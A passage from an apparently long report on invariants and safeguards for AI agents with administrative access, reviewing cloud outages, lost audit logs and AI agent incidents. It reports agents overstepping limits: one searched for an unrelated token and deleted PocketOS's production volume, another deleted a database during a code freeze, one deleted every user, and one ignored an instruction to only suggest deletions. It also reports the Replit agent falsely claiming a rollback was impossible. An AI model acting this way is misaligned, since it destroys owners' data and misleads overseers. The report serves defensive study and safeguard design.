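A limit on repair time would have helped even without that test. Such a limit could block further deletions once everything already deleted would take more than a day to restore. Atlassian's initial method restored 112 sites in about nine days, or roughly 12 a day. At that rate, the limit would have stopped the script after about a dozen sites, about 20 seconds after it started. A limit on the number of deletions would work less well, because the intended job also involved hundreds of deletions, though of an app that customers no longer needed. Atlassian would have needed to run a drill beforehand to learn its restoration rate.

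### Permanent deletion beside soft delete

Atlassian's script could also have marked the sites for deletion without destroying them, and staff could then have reversed the mistake by removing the marks. Information Age's *Atlassian back online after huge stuff up* (2022) quotes a company statement that staff ran the script in "the wrong execution mode" as well as with the wrong identifiers. Because of the mode, they had to rebuild each site from backups.

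This mode effectively sets *T*hold to zero for the live copy, so recovery depends entirely on backups. A check that blocked permanent deletion would have caught the mistake without having to interpret any identifiers. Companies do have to destroy some data, for example to comply with privacy law, but they can restrict permanent deletion to a separate program that accepts only objects that have been marked for at least *T*hold. If an agent can only mark objects, it can't destroy one by choosing the wrong setting.

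After the outage, Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised to make soft delete compulsory. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing to delay the deletion of sites.

Soft delete made a mistake much less serious after the Azure AD outage, when a synchronisation fault made some customers' files disappear from shared folders. According to iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage*, the files went to Recycle Bins, and customers could fix the problem by restarting their machines or waiting a day. Soft delete does not prevent the initial disruption, though. Atlassian's customers would have lost access to their sites on 5 April whether the deletion was soft or permanent.

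### Blank values read as "all" or "default"

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. If Cloudflare withdraws an announcement, traffic can no longer reach those addresses. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. In February 2026, Cloudflare automated this work as part of the safety programme that followed its outages the previous autumn.

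*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) includes the faulty line of code. A clean-up task was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the flag `pending_delete` without a value. The server read the missing value as an empty string and returned every customer's prefixes. The task treated them all as awaiting deletion and began deleting them.

The query included a limit, which makes the bug harder for a reviewer to spot because the line contains the right word and looks finished. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, first thought the query's author had forgotten the limit, a mistake familiar from earlier jobs. Cloudflare's tests also missed the bug, because they covered the steps a customer would take but not a task that deletes customers' settings on its own.

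The task withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC, before an engineer stopped it. Many customers could announce their prefixes again through the dashboard. But about 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to reload those settings across the network. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service uses Cloudflare, found its prefixes locked and had to wait until 21:57 for full service. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

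Each deletion looked valid on its own, since the prefix existed and the task had permission to remove it. Checking each prefix against the separate table of prefixes awaiting deletion could still have blocked the deletions. Rerunning the task's own query would have produced the same wrong answer.

Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker, a mechanism that stops changes when they are too fast or too broad. The task withdrew 22 prefixes a minute on average, so a limit of 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in a little over two minutes, but would still have disrupted service for some customers. A lower limit would reduce the damage but would also interrupt the legitimate removal of a large customer's prefixes.

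Cloudflare's engineers had made a similar mistake by hand in March 2025. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how they replaced the credentials that R2, the company's file storage service, uses to reach its stored data. Their command-line tool uses an environment called "default" if the user doesn't name one. The engineers left the name out, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the service. They then deleted the old credentials. For 67 minutes, every write to R2 failed, as did about 35% of reads. The engineers left the name out again while trying to fix the problem.

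The deletion invariant would not have prevented this outage, because it need not cover replaceable credentials. The missing safeguard was a test of the replacement. Cloudflare now requires staff to find the new credential in the storage system's logs before they delete the old one. A pre-execution check could impose the same condition on an agent.

A parameter left blank can also cause damage long after someone runs the command. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for it, a group of servers reserved for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that they left one parameter blank and the system applied a default term of one year, which they did not know about. When the year ended, in May 2024, the system deleted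 the private cloud.

Google warns customers before carrying out a deletion they requested. UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested the deletion, even though it needed a warning more than a customer who had requested one would. A safer rule would require a warning based on what a deletion would do, regardless of who or what started it.

A check on the 2023 command would have shown only that it created servers. The check could have blocked the command only by treating an expiry date as a scheduled deletion. A timer later triggered the deletion, so there was no new command to check. An agent could cause the same kind of delayed deletion by leaving an optional field empty when it creates a server, and the company might have replaced the agent by the time the server is deleted.

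The easiest remedy is to reject blanks in any command that deletes or replaces something, and in any setting that can lead to a deletion later. Anyone who means "all" or "never expires" then has to write it. Checking the format of the inputs is not enough if the format allows an empty field. Unexpected blanks can cause other kinds of outage too. In the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, they crashed the software that authorises requests. Rejecting blanks would not stop an agent that writes "all" by mistake, so a company also needs to limit how much damage a mistake can do.

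### Copies under the same authority

UniSuper had kept duplicates of its systems to protect against this sort of loss. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said the duplicates were in two "geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google's later report, to which UniSuper now refers readers for clarification, describes one private cloud spread across two zones of a single region. Under either description, both copies belonged to the same subscription, so the distance between them could protect against a fire or a power cut but not against a command to delete the subscription.

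Two sets of backups survived. One was in Google Cloud Storage, in the same region as the deleted servers, and survived because it belonged to a separate service that the expiry did not affect. The other was with a different provider, where no Google command could affect it. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* notes that the joint statement credited the outside backups, and that both organisations later stressed the role of the Google backups. UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) reports that the fund lost no member data and restored all its systems within 14 days.

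The backups at Google survived this deletion, but they would have become unreachable if Google had suspended or deleted UniSuper's whole account, as it suspended Railway's in 2026. Under the deletion invariant, two copies count as separate only if no account, subscription or timer within the agent's reach can destroy both.

Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), gave similar advice a few weeks later, in a letter of 3 June to all the institutions it supervises. In an appendix, it advised that no single account or person should have permission to change or delete both the live system and its backups. APRA did not link the letter to UniSuper. A program can easily check this rule against a list of permissions, but UniSuper's duplicates show that the rule needs to cover automatic processes as well as accounts and people.

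UniSuper satisfied the deletion invariant throughout because it always had at least one usable backup, but restoration still took up to two weeks. Atlassian's customers had the same experience. The invariant prevents permanent loss, but a company that can't operate for two weeks without its systems also needs to ensure that people can restore each protected object within a time the company chooses, which it can test only by restoring something.

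### Logs that disappeared without an alarm

On 2 September 2024, a fix for a bug in Microsoft's log collection service triggered a different bug in the monitoring programs that upload log data, and some logs were permanently lost. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and two weeks later began restarting the programs periodically as a workaround, which was only partly effective. Stewart's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* gives the affected period as 2 to 19 September, while Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* extends it to 3 October for some services.

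The gaps affected several kinds of record:

- sign-in and activity logs from Entra ID;
- security alerts in Sentinel, Microsoft's tool for detecting attacks;
- diagnostic logs sent through Azure Monitor;
- the history of what customers had signed with Trusted Signing, a service that certifies software;
- logs from virtual desktops, healthcare interfaces and two tools for automating office work.

A customer who found a suspicious account in October might therefore be unable to tell who had used it in September, or whether an attacker had signed in at all. Because some records were lost, the absence of a record no longer showed that no one had signed in, though surviving records were still good evidence of sign-ins. Microsoft said a security compromise did not cause the fault, but customers still couldn't rule out unrelated attacks on their own systems during those weeks.

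OpenAI had a longer gap in a log more relevant to the audit invariant. In November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones and failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish audit records. OpenAI (2026) reports that the service dropped records of people and programs creating, changing and deleting API keys, service accounts, users and projects. A customer noticed, and OpenAI fixed the fault on 19 February 2026. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in audit records, and an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might otherwise have caught the problem.

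OpenAI has been rebuilding what it can from other data. For some kinds of change it can recover only the latest update to each object, and it cannot recover the field showing who made the change. An administrator could see that a service account appeared in December but could not tell from this log whether a colleague, an intruder or an AI agent had created it. OpenAI is now storing that field in a second place.

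A customer's pre-execution check could not have blocked either change, because each happened inside the provider's own systems. OpenAI could have checked its own migration, but that check would have had to list this variable as one that controlled the log. Customers can protect themselves only by keeping their own record. For example, their pre-execution check could save each of the agent's commands to an archive with another provider before the command runs. That archive would not include actions by people or other programs.

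The check is more likely to work when somebody switches off logging by command. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that left no record in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents in August 2025. A person with permission to edit an agent could remove its sign-in requirement, turn off the recording of its conversations and publish the result. Outsiders could then have extracted the agent's data without leaving a trace. A check that enforced the guard invariant would have blocked the command to turn off recording if the company had listed that setting among its safeguards. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October, but Datadog Security Labs later found that two of the events were again not being logged reliably. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem.

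A missing log does less harm when the original records survive elsewhere for long enough. From 17 February to 17 November 2025, some Entra sign-in records did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious activity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) notes that customers could still find the records in Entra, if they had kept them. When Microsoft disclosed the gap on 16 March 2026, a customer with a *T*log of one year had already lost the first month of the missing records, and one with a *T*log of six months could recover only the last two months. Both settings are within the range that CNIL recommends.

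People usually take much longer to notice lost logs than lost services. Atlassian's customers complained within eight minutes, and Cloudflare's engineers were investigating the withdrawn prefixes within 17 minutes. OpenAI's missing records went unnoticed for about three months. People look at audit logs mainly when something else has gone wrong. SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 log data contains no sign that part of it is missing.

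A company can find such gaps sooner by making test entries. For example, a program creates and deletes a dummy account, then checks that both records reach the archive within the permitted delay *δ*. If either is missing, the program blocks further changes by the agent until somebody finds out why. The program has to test every kind of administrative action, because the faults at OpenAI and in Copilot Studio affected only some kinds.

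Detecting a partial loss of logs requires repeated tests. In November 2024, a blank configuration file at Cloudflare indicated that no customers wanted their logs. A safety mechanism then sent the logs of every customer, which overloaded the system that holds logs until delivery. Cloudflare (2024) reports that over three and a half hours it lost about 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers. If records disappear at random at that rate, a single test entry still arrives 45% of the time, but five all arrive less than 2% of the time. Real losses tend to be concentrated in particular machines and periods, so the test entries also need to be spread across machines and times.

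## Incidents in which AI agents deleted data, users or environments

AI agents have deleted production databases and, in one reported case, every user of a system, including its administrator. Several of these agents deleted things nobody had asked them to delete, whereas the automation at Atlassian and Google did what it was programmed to do. The owners' losses depended mostly on whether a copy survived somewhere the agent could not reach.

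### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a hosting company that went down a month later when Google suspended its account. Some outlets date the deletion to the 25th, but the founder's post describes a Friday afternoon.

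In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API one request with the `volumeDelete` command and the volume's identifier. The API did not require confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the production database and its backups.

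The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of those customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees about the token and the request, and adds that the API handled the agent's request like one from any script with a valid token. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours, during which a user could have cancelled it, but the API had no such delay.

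Abdelwahab also says the backups only looked lost. The old part of the API that the agent used had marked them as deleted along with the volume, so the dashboard showed them as unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the recovery was apparently complete. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

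The two accounts conflict over whether Railway tokens could be limited. Crane says every Railway token is all-powerful and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but that the choice was not obvious on its token page. Those limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the database, so Crane's complaint has some merit even if Abdelwahab is right.

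Crane and Railway also explain the long wait differently. Crane blames the lack of any recovery plan. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson says a support engineer had thought somebody else was already handling the request. In a comment preserved in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026), Crane accepts that PocketOS made one mistake by keeping a production key on its computer.

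Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. A language model writes such an answer after the event, so it is good evidence of which rules were in the agent's instructions but poor evidence of why the agent ignored them. One rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Read literally, that rule did not apply, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

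PocketOS satisfied the deletion invariant only if copies held by its provider, Railway, count. Railway's staff could restore the database, but PocketOS could not, and for two days PocketOS did not know that a usable copy existed. A company should count a provider's copy only if its own staff can restore from it or the provider has agreed to restore it within a stated time.

PocketOS had also underestimated how much the agent could access, which included everything permitted by any token it could read. Disabling Cursor's own access after the deletion would not have disabled the token. Before an agent starts work on a computer, somebody should search that computer for stored secrets and find out what each one permits.

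The new 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. But if data were deleted on a Friday afternoon, the delay would end on Sunday afternoon, too early for a firm that discovered the deletion on Monday morning.

### Accounts of agents changing who has access

The incident closest to a full lockout comes from *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, by Zitadel, a company that sells sign-in and account management. In it, an unnamed team is using an agent to build an application and gives it a service account with broad permissions so that it can create and manage users. Partway through the session, the agent deletes every user, including the administrator, and the team has no account left to sign in with.

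This account is weak evidence because it is second-hand and undated, and it includes neither a log nor the agent's name. Zitadel also has a commercial interest in the story, since its article ends by inviting readers to join a waiting list for a Zitadel product. The account leaves out how the team recovered and whether the application had real users yet. The story is still plausible, because many service accounts have permission to delete users.

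If the incident happened as described, *N* fell to zero and violated the access invariant even though every component was working. The service account was allowed to delete users, so a permission check would have allowed each deletion, but a check that computed *N* would have blocked deletion of the last administrator.

The service account may have survived, since Zitadel mentions only the deletion of users. If so, the agent could have created a new administrator, and so could anyone on the team who had the service account's secret. In this situation AG EF Good is true, but the stronger formula, AG ⟨⟨people⟩⟩F Good, may be false. A team locked out in this way should look for that secret first.

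Weber's *An AI agent rewrote a Fortune 50 security policy* relays a story that George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told at the 2026 RSAC conference. An agent with valid credentials at one of the 50 largest American companies removed a restriction from the company's security policy to fix a problem. The guard invariant forbids this if the restriction was one of the company's safeguards. But Kurtz did not name the company, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such events.

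As of December 2026, well-documented cases of agents locking out administrators or weakening access rules are hard to find. Such lockouts may be rare, perhaps because few companies yet let an agent manage administrators' accounts. Or they may go unreported, since they are easier to hide from customers than a deleted database.

### The dispute over AWS and Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had played a part in at least two outages at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in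 another incident.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that there was a second incident.

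The accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Kiro was in use in both, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies the central claim, that an agent deleted the environment.

Amazon's best argument is that the right permissions would have prevented the outage. With the same faulty role, an engineer's mistake or a badly written script would have done equal damage. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, 2026). Presumably, somebody either approved the deletion or had turned that request off.

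However, an excessive permission does no harm until somebody uses it. Engineers can be able to delete a live environment for years and never do it, because deletion is a strange way to fix a small fault. If Kiro chose to delete the environment, the agent turned a harmless mistake into an outage. The newspaper's sources also said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers in both incidents did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Amazon has since made peer review compulsory for access to production. This suggests that it saw the missing review as part of the problem, although it might have done the same after a purely human error.

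Both sides have reasons to be biased. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that the company set a target for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some may resent that target.

Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- The log of the session would show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro proposed the deletion, and whether anyone saw the proposal before it ran.
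- The role's intended permissions would show whether a correct setup would have blocked the deletion or only required a second person to approve it.
- Repeated trials in a copy of the environment, with the same task and the same permissions, would show how often Kiro and how often human engineers choose to delete it.

AWS presumably has the log and the role's history. AWS's claim that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" implies that a person with the same permissions would have been about as likely to cause the outage, and only the trials could test that.

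A similar argument followed in March over outages at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that somebody removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool therefore seems to have contributed, although the wiki could also have misled someone who read it directly.

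### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). An agent that has just made a serious mistake is therefore a poor source on whether people can undo it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

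Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, has published a much fuller account of his own accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to move another website to AWS. Both sites used Terraform, which keeps a state file listing everything it has built. On the evening of 26 February 2026, the accident happened in steps:

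1. Claude advised keeping the two sites' setups separate. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.
3. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
4. Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems.
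5. Claude proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this logical and did not stop it.

The command destroyed the whole course platform, including the database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev could not see any backup, so he paid for a higher level of AWS support. AWS found a snapshot that was not visible to him and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

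A reviewer could not have told from the words `terraform destroy` whether the command was safe, because its effect depended on the state file. The wrong identifiers at Atlassian caused the same problem. A check would have had to list the objects the command would destroy and compare them with the duplicates Grigorev wanted to remove.

Grigorev accepts the blame. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and each night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and tests it with a simple query. He also switched on deletion protection, but he notes that anyone can remove it with an explicit command. Deletion protection would satisfy the guard invariant only if the agent had no permission to issue that command.

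### Deletions later in 2026

Three reports from July 2026 describe newer models making similar mistakes. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Reportedly Deleted Software Engineer's Production Database During Local Testing* (2026), the engineer Bruno Lemos asked an agent to create sample data for testing. The agent ran the project's tests, whose clean-up step emptied the table of users and everything linked to it. The address the project listed for its test database led to the live one, so an engineer running the same tests by hand would also have emptied the table.

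Three days earlier, an agent running the same model had deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's home folder. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the OpenAI team responsible for the agent, said such deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that identifies the home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake.

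Owners have not always recovered everything that agents deleted. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 wiped a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that in October an agent with access to a production server erased the finished edit of a television season, and that months of work were lost because the backups also failed.

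An accident in February 2026 shows how the revocation invariant can fail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry that software wrote from news reports, says that an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue repeatedly tried to stop it remotely, but failed and had to intervene physically. Zitadel adds that Yue had asked the agent only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary that left this instruction out. An instruction that exists only in the conversation cannot serve as a safeguard under the guard invariant, because the agent's own software can erase it.

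The table shows which invariant each of the main incidents broke. For the deletion invariant, a copy counts only if the owner could restore it without special help from the provider.

| Incident | Invariant broken | What allowed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | None: a rollback remained available | The platform's rollback |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Unclear, since Amazon has not published the details | AWS restored the service, after 13 hours by the newspaper's account |
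| Yue's emails, February 2026 | Revocation | Yue stopped the agent in person |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deletion | A hidden snapshot at AWS, in about 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deletion | Railway's copies, by 27 April |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Deletion | Backups, for part of the data |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Deletion | Nothing |
| Zitadel's unnamed team, undated | Access | Zitadel does not say |

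PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data from hidden copies that their providers held, but neither had planned to rely on those copies. Crane reached Railway's chief executive through a public post that drew wide attention, and Grigorev paid for faster support. A customer who did neither might have waited much longer, perhaps until the provider had deleted its copy as well.

### Model, permissions or platform

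After each of these incidents, people argued about what was at fault. Many security specialists blame permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. In Security Magazine, one specialist called the PocketOS incident a clear failure of identity management and wanted a separate layer to validate each command before it reaches production. Crane mostly blames the platforms, Railway for its API and backups, and Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not stop destructive commands.

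The case against the model is simpler, because nobody at PocketOS asked for a deletion. The token sat harmlessly in its file until an agent went looking for one. Companies will never find every forgotten token, so an agent that searches for credentials to get past an obstacle is dangerous even when its users are careful. Abdelwahab partly agrees, and argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. But people don't always stop either, since Cloudflare's engineers repeated their own mistake in March 2025.

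Each party is right about a different factor. Suppose an agent carries out *n* tasks. On each task it attempts an unwanted deletion with probability *p*, the permissions and the platform let the attempt through with probability *q*, and people then fail to restore the data with probability *u*. The expected number of permanent losses is

*n* × *p* × *q* × *u*.

As an illustration, suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks, with a 0.001 chance of attempting a deletion in each (*p*), a 0.1 chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*), and a 0.1 chance that a completed deletion cannot be undone (*u*). On average, the agent would attempt ten deletions and complete one, and the chance of a permanent loss would be about one in ten. Halving any of the three probabilities halves that risk. The model's developer mainly affects *p*, the customer affects *q* by choosing permissions, and the platform affects both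 *q* and *u*.

The PocketOS data would have survived if the model had asked before deleting it, if the token had been unable to delete volumes, or if the API had delayed the deletion. Any of these changes alone would have been enough, so lawyers and insurers will have to divide responsibility on some basis other than a single cause.

To prevent the next loss, organisations should probably start with permissions and recovery, because they can inspect a token's powers and test a backup before the agent starts work, but cannot inspect *p* in the same way. A better model lowers *p*, but companies tend to give better models more work, and if *p* falls tenfold while *n* rises tenfold, they lose as much data as before. The model still matters, since each attempt it avoids leaves one fewer for the other defences to catch.

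### What collections of incidents count

Several organisations collect reports of such accidents, each under its own rules. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm that deployed AI systems caused or nearly caused. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) combined it with another public collection, for a total of 3,754 records. A search for agent products and for words such as "agent" and "bot" helped narrow these to 979. The researchers then checked the source reports and excluded cases without a real agent, which left 695. Many of these cases do not involve administration, because the study covers every kind of failure between agents and people.

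*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates actual harm from demonstrations. It counts the Replit deletion as harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which the registry counts as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. A company estimating its risk needs this distinction because the number of demonstrated attacks depends on how much time researchers have.

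*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) identifies 188 cases, drawn from 7,246 public reports, in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera, the data security company that published the figure, describes it differently in a post for programmers, saying it confirmed 344 cases of real harm to organisations, of which 188 "hit production". These descriptions need not cover the same cases, since accidents can do harm outside production and attackers can cause harm within it. The figure is a vendor's count and shows little more than that such accidents are not isolated.

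Entries can also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* states that Grigorev lost the data, but AWS restored it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* does not mention that PocketOS's data was recovered. A reader relying on these two entries would count two permanent losses, although the data was recovered in both cases.

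Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these collections, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm. If people made 990,000 changes and caused ten disasters, while agents made 10,000 changes and caused one, a collection would list ten times as many disasters caused by people, but agents would be about ten times as dangerous per change. If agents had instead made a million changes and caused one disaster, they would be about a tenth as dangerous per change as people.

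The Paypers reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which a security vendor commissioned. Nearly two-thirds said their organisation had had an incident involving AI agents in the past year, and 43% of those reported disruption to their operations. A firm that runs ten agents counts the same as one that runs ten thousand, so the survey measures the share of firms affected, not the risk per task.

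A report also can't show whether a person in the agent's place would have done the same. Grigorev might have run `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file himself, and anyone could have made the same mistake with Lemos's tests. It seems less likely that an engineer at PocketOS would have searched the disk for a token to delete a volume that nobody had mentioned. To find out, researchers would have to give people and agents the same task with the same permissions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has begun part of this work by turning real incidents into tests that researchers can rerun with agents. Such tests can show how often a model repeats a mistake in the same situation, but not how often the situation arises.

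## Safeguards that identity and cloud platforms already enforce

Railway added a waiting period to its API only after an agent had deleted a customer's database. The largest cloud platforms have offered such safeguards for years, mainly to protect customers from their own mistakes. The platform enforces them, so they work regardless of an agent's instructions. But many can be turned off, and an agent with broad permissions may be able to do so.

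### Lockout checks on keys and storage

Every encryption key in AWS's key management service has a policy that lists who may use the key and who may manage it. If a new policy left nobody able to edit it, the customer could not correct the mistake. AWS therefore rejects a new policy unless it lets whoever submitted it change the policy again, according to *PutKeyPolicy*.

When the caller is an agent, this test protects only the agent's access. Suppose an agent rewrites the policy on the key that encrypts the small company's backups to name only itself. AWS accepts the new policy because the agent can still change it, but no person at the company can now manage the key. The access invariant would block this change because it counts only people's access.

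The lockout test also misses some faulty policies. A policy statement has no effect if it lacks the element that names the permitted actions. The AWS console reports this as an error, but the API accepts the policy and reports success. If an agent left that element out of a statement meant to give three administrators control of a key, it would see no sign of the mistake. The test would still pass as long as the agent's own statement was complete.

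A caller can skip the test by setting the `BypassPolicyLockoutSafetyCheck` parameter to true. AWS intends this for callers who want to give up control of a key, and warns that it raises the risk of the key becoming unmanageable. A company can write a permission rule that refuses any request containing the parameter. A person can still take a key away from an agent by submitting the new policy themselves, because they keep control of the key and so the request passes the test without a bypass.

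AWS asks for confirmation before a policy on stored files removes the caller's right to change that policy later. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for one of AWS's programming libraries, describes the setting that gives this confirmation, which is a line in the request. An agent can include that line as easily as a person can, so the confirmation prevents oversights but not bad decisions.

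According to AWS's *DeleteBucketPolicy*, the root user of the account that owns a storage bucket can also undo a lockout by reading, replacing or deleting the bucket's policy, even if that policy explicitly denies the root user access. This is a better design than the test on encryption keys because it works regardless of who made the change or what the new policy contains. However, it requires a working root sign-in, and the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted root sign-in too.

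### Rules that keep a last administrator

Other platforms have safeguards like Entra ID's block on deleting the last Global Administrator. Azure blocks the removal of the last Owner role from a subscription, the unit in which customers buy and control its services. Google Cloud has a similar rule for projects that don't belong to an organisation. Within an organisation, administrators at a higher level can usually restore access to a project, so the rule matters less there.

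In the access invariant's notation, such a rule requires only *N* ≥ 1 when every component is working. At the small company, an agent could remove four of the five accounts with repair rights without violating the rule, and the fifth might need a hardware key from a safe two hours away. The rule also protects an account or role whether or not a person can use it. In Azure, for example, the last Owner can be a service account, possibly the agent's own.

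### Emergency accounts in practice

Platforms leave customers to enforce the rest of the access invariant. Microsoft recommends two or more emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud and sign in with a passkey or, at companies that already issue digital certificates, a certificate.

Microsoft suggests putting the accounts in a dedicated group, such as "EmergencyAccess", and excluding that group from every rule that blocks or restricts sign-in. The group's membership list then matters as much as the rules. An agent that can edit groups but not rules could remove E1 from the group, making it subject to the laptop rule, or add an ordinary account, exempting that account from every restriction. The group therefore belongs among the safeguards in *G*.

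Microsoft lets customers choose between individual accounts and shared ones, whose credentials several administrators can fetch from a safe. Individual accounts show who did what and let people work from home, while shared accounts can still be used when one administrator is ill. A company with enough hardware keys could have both.

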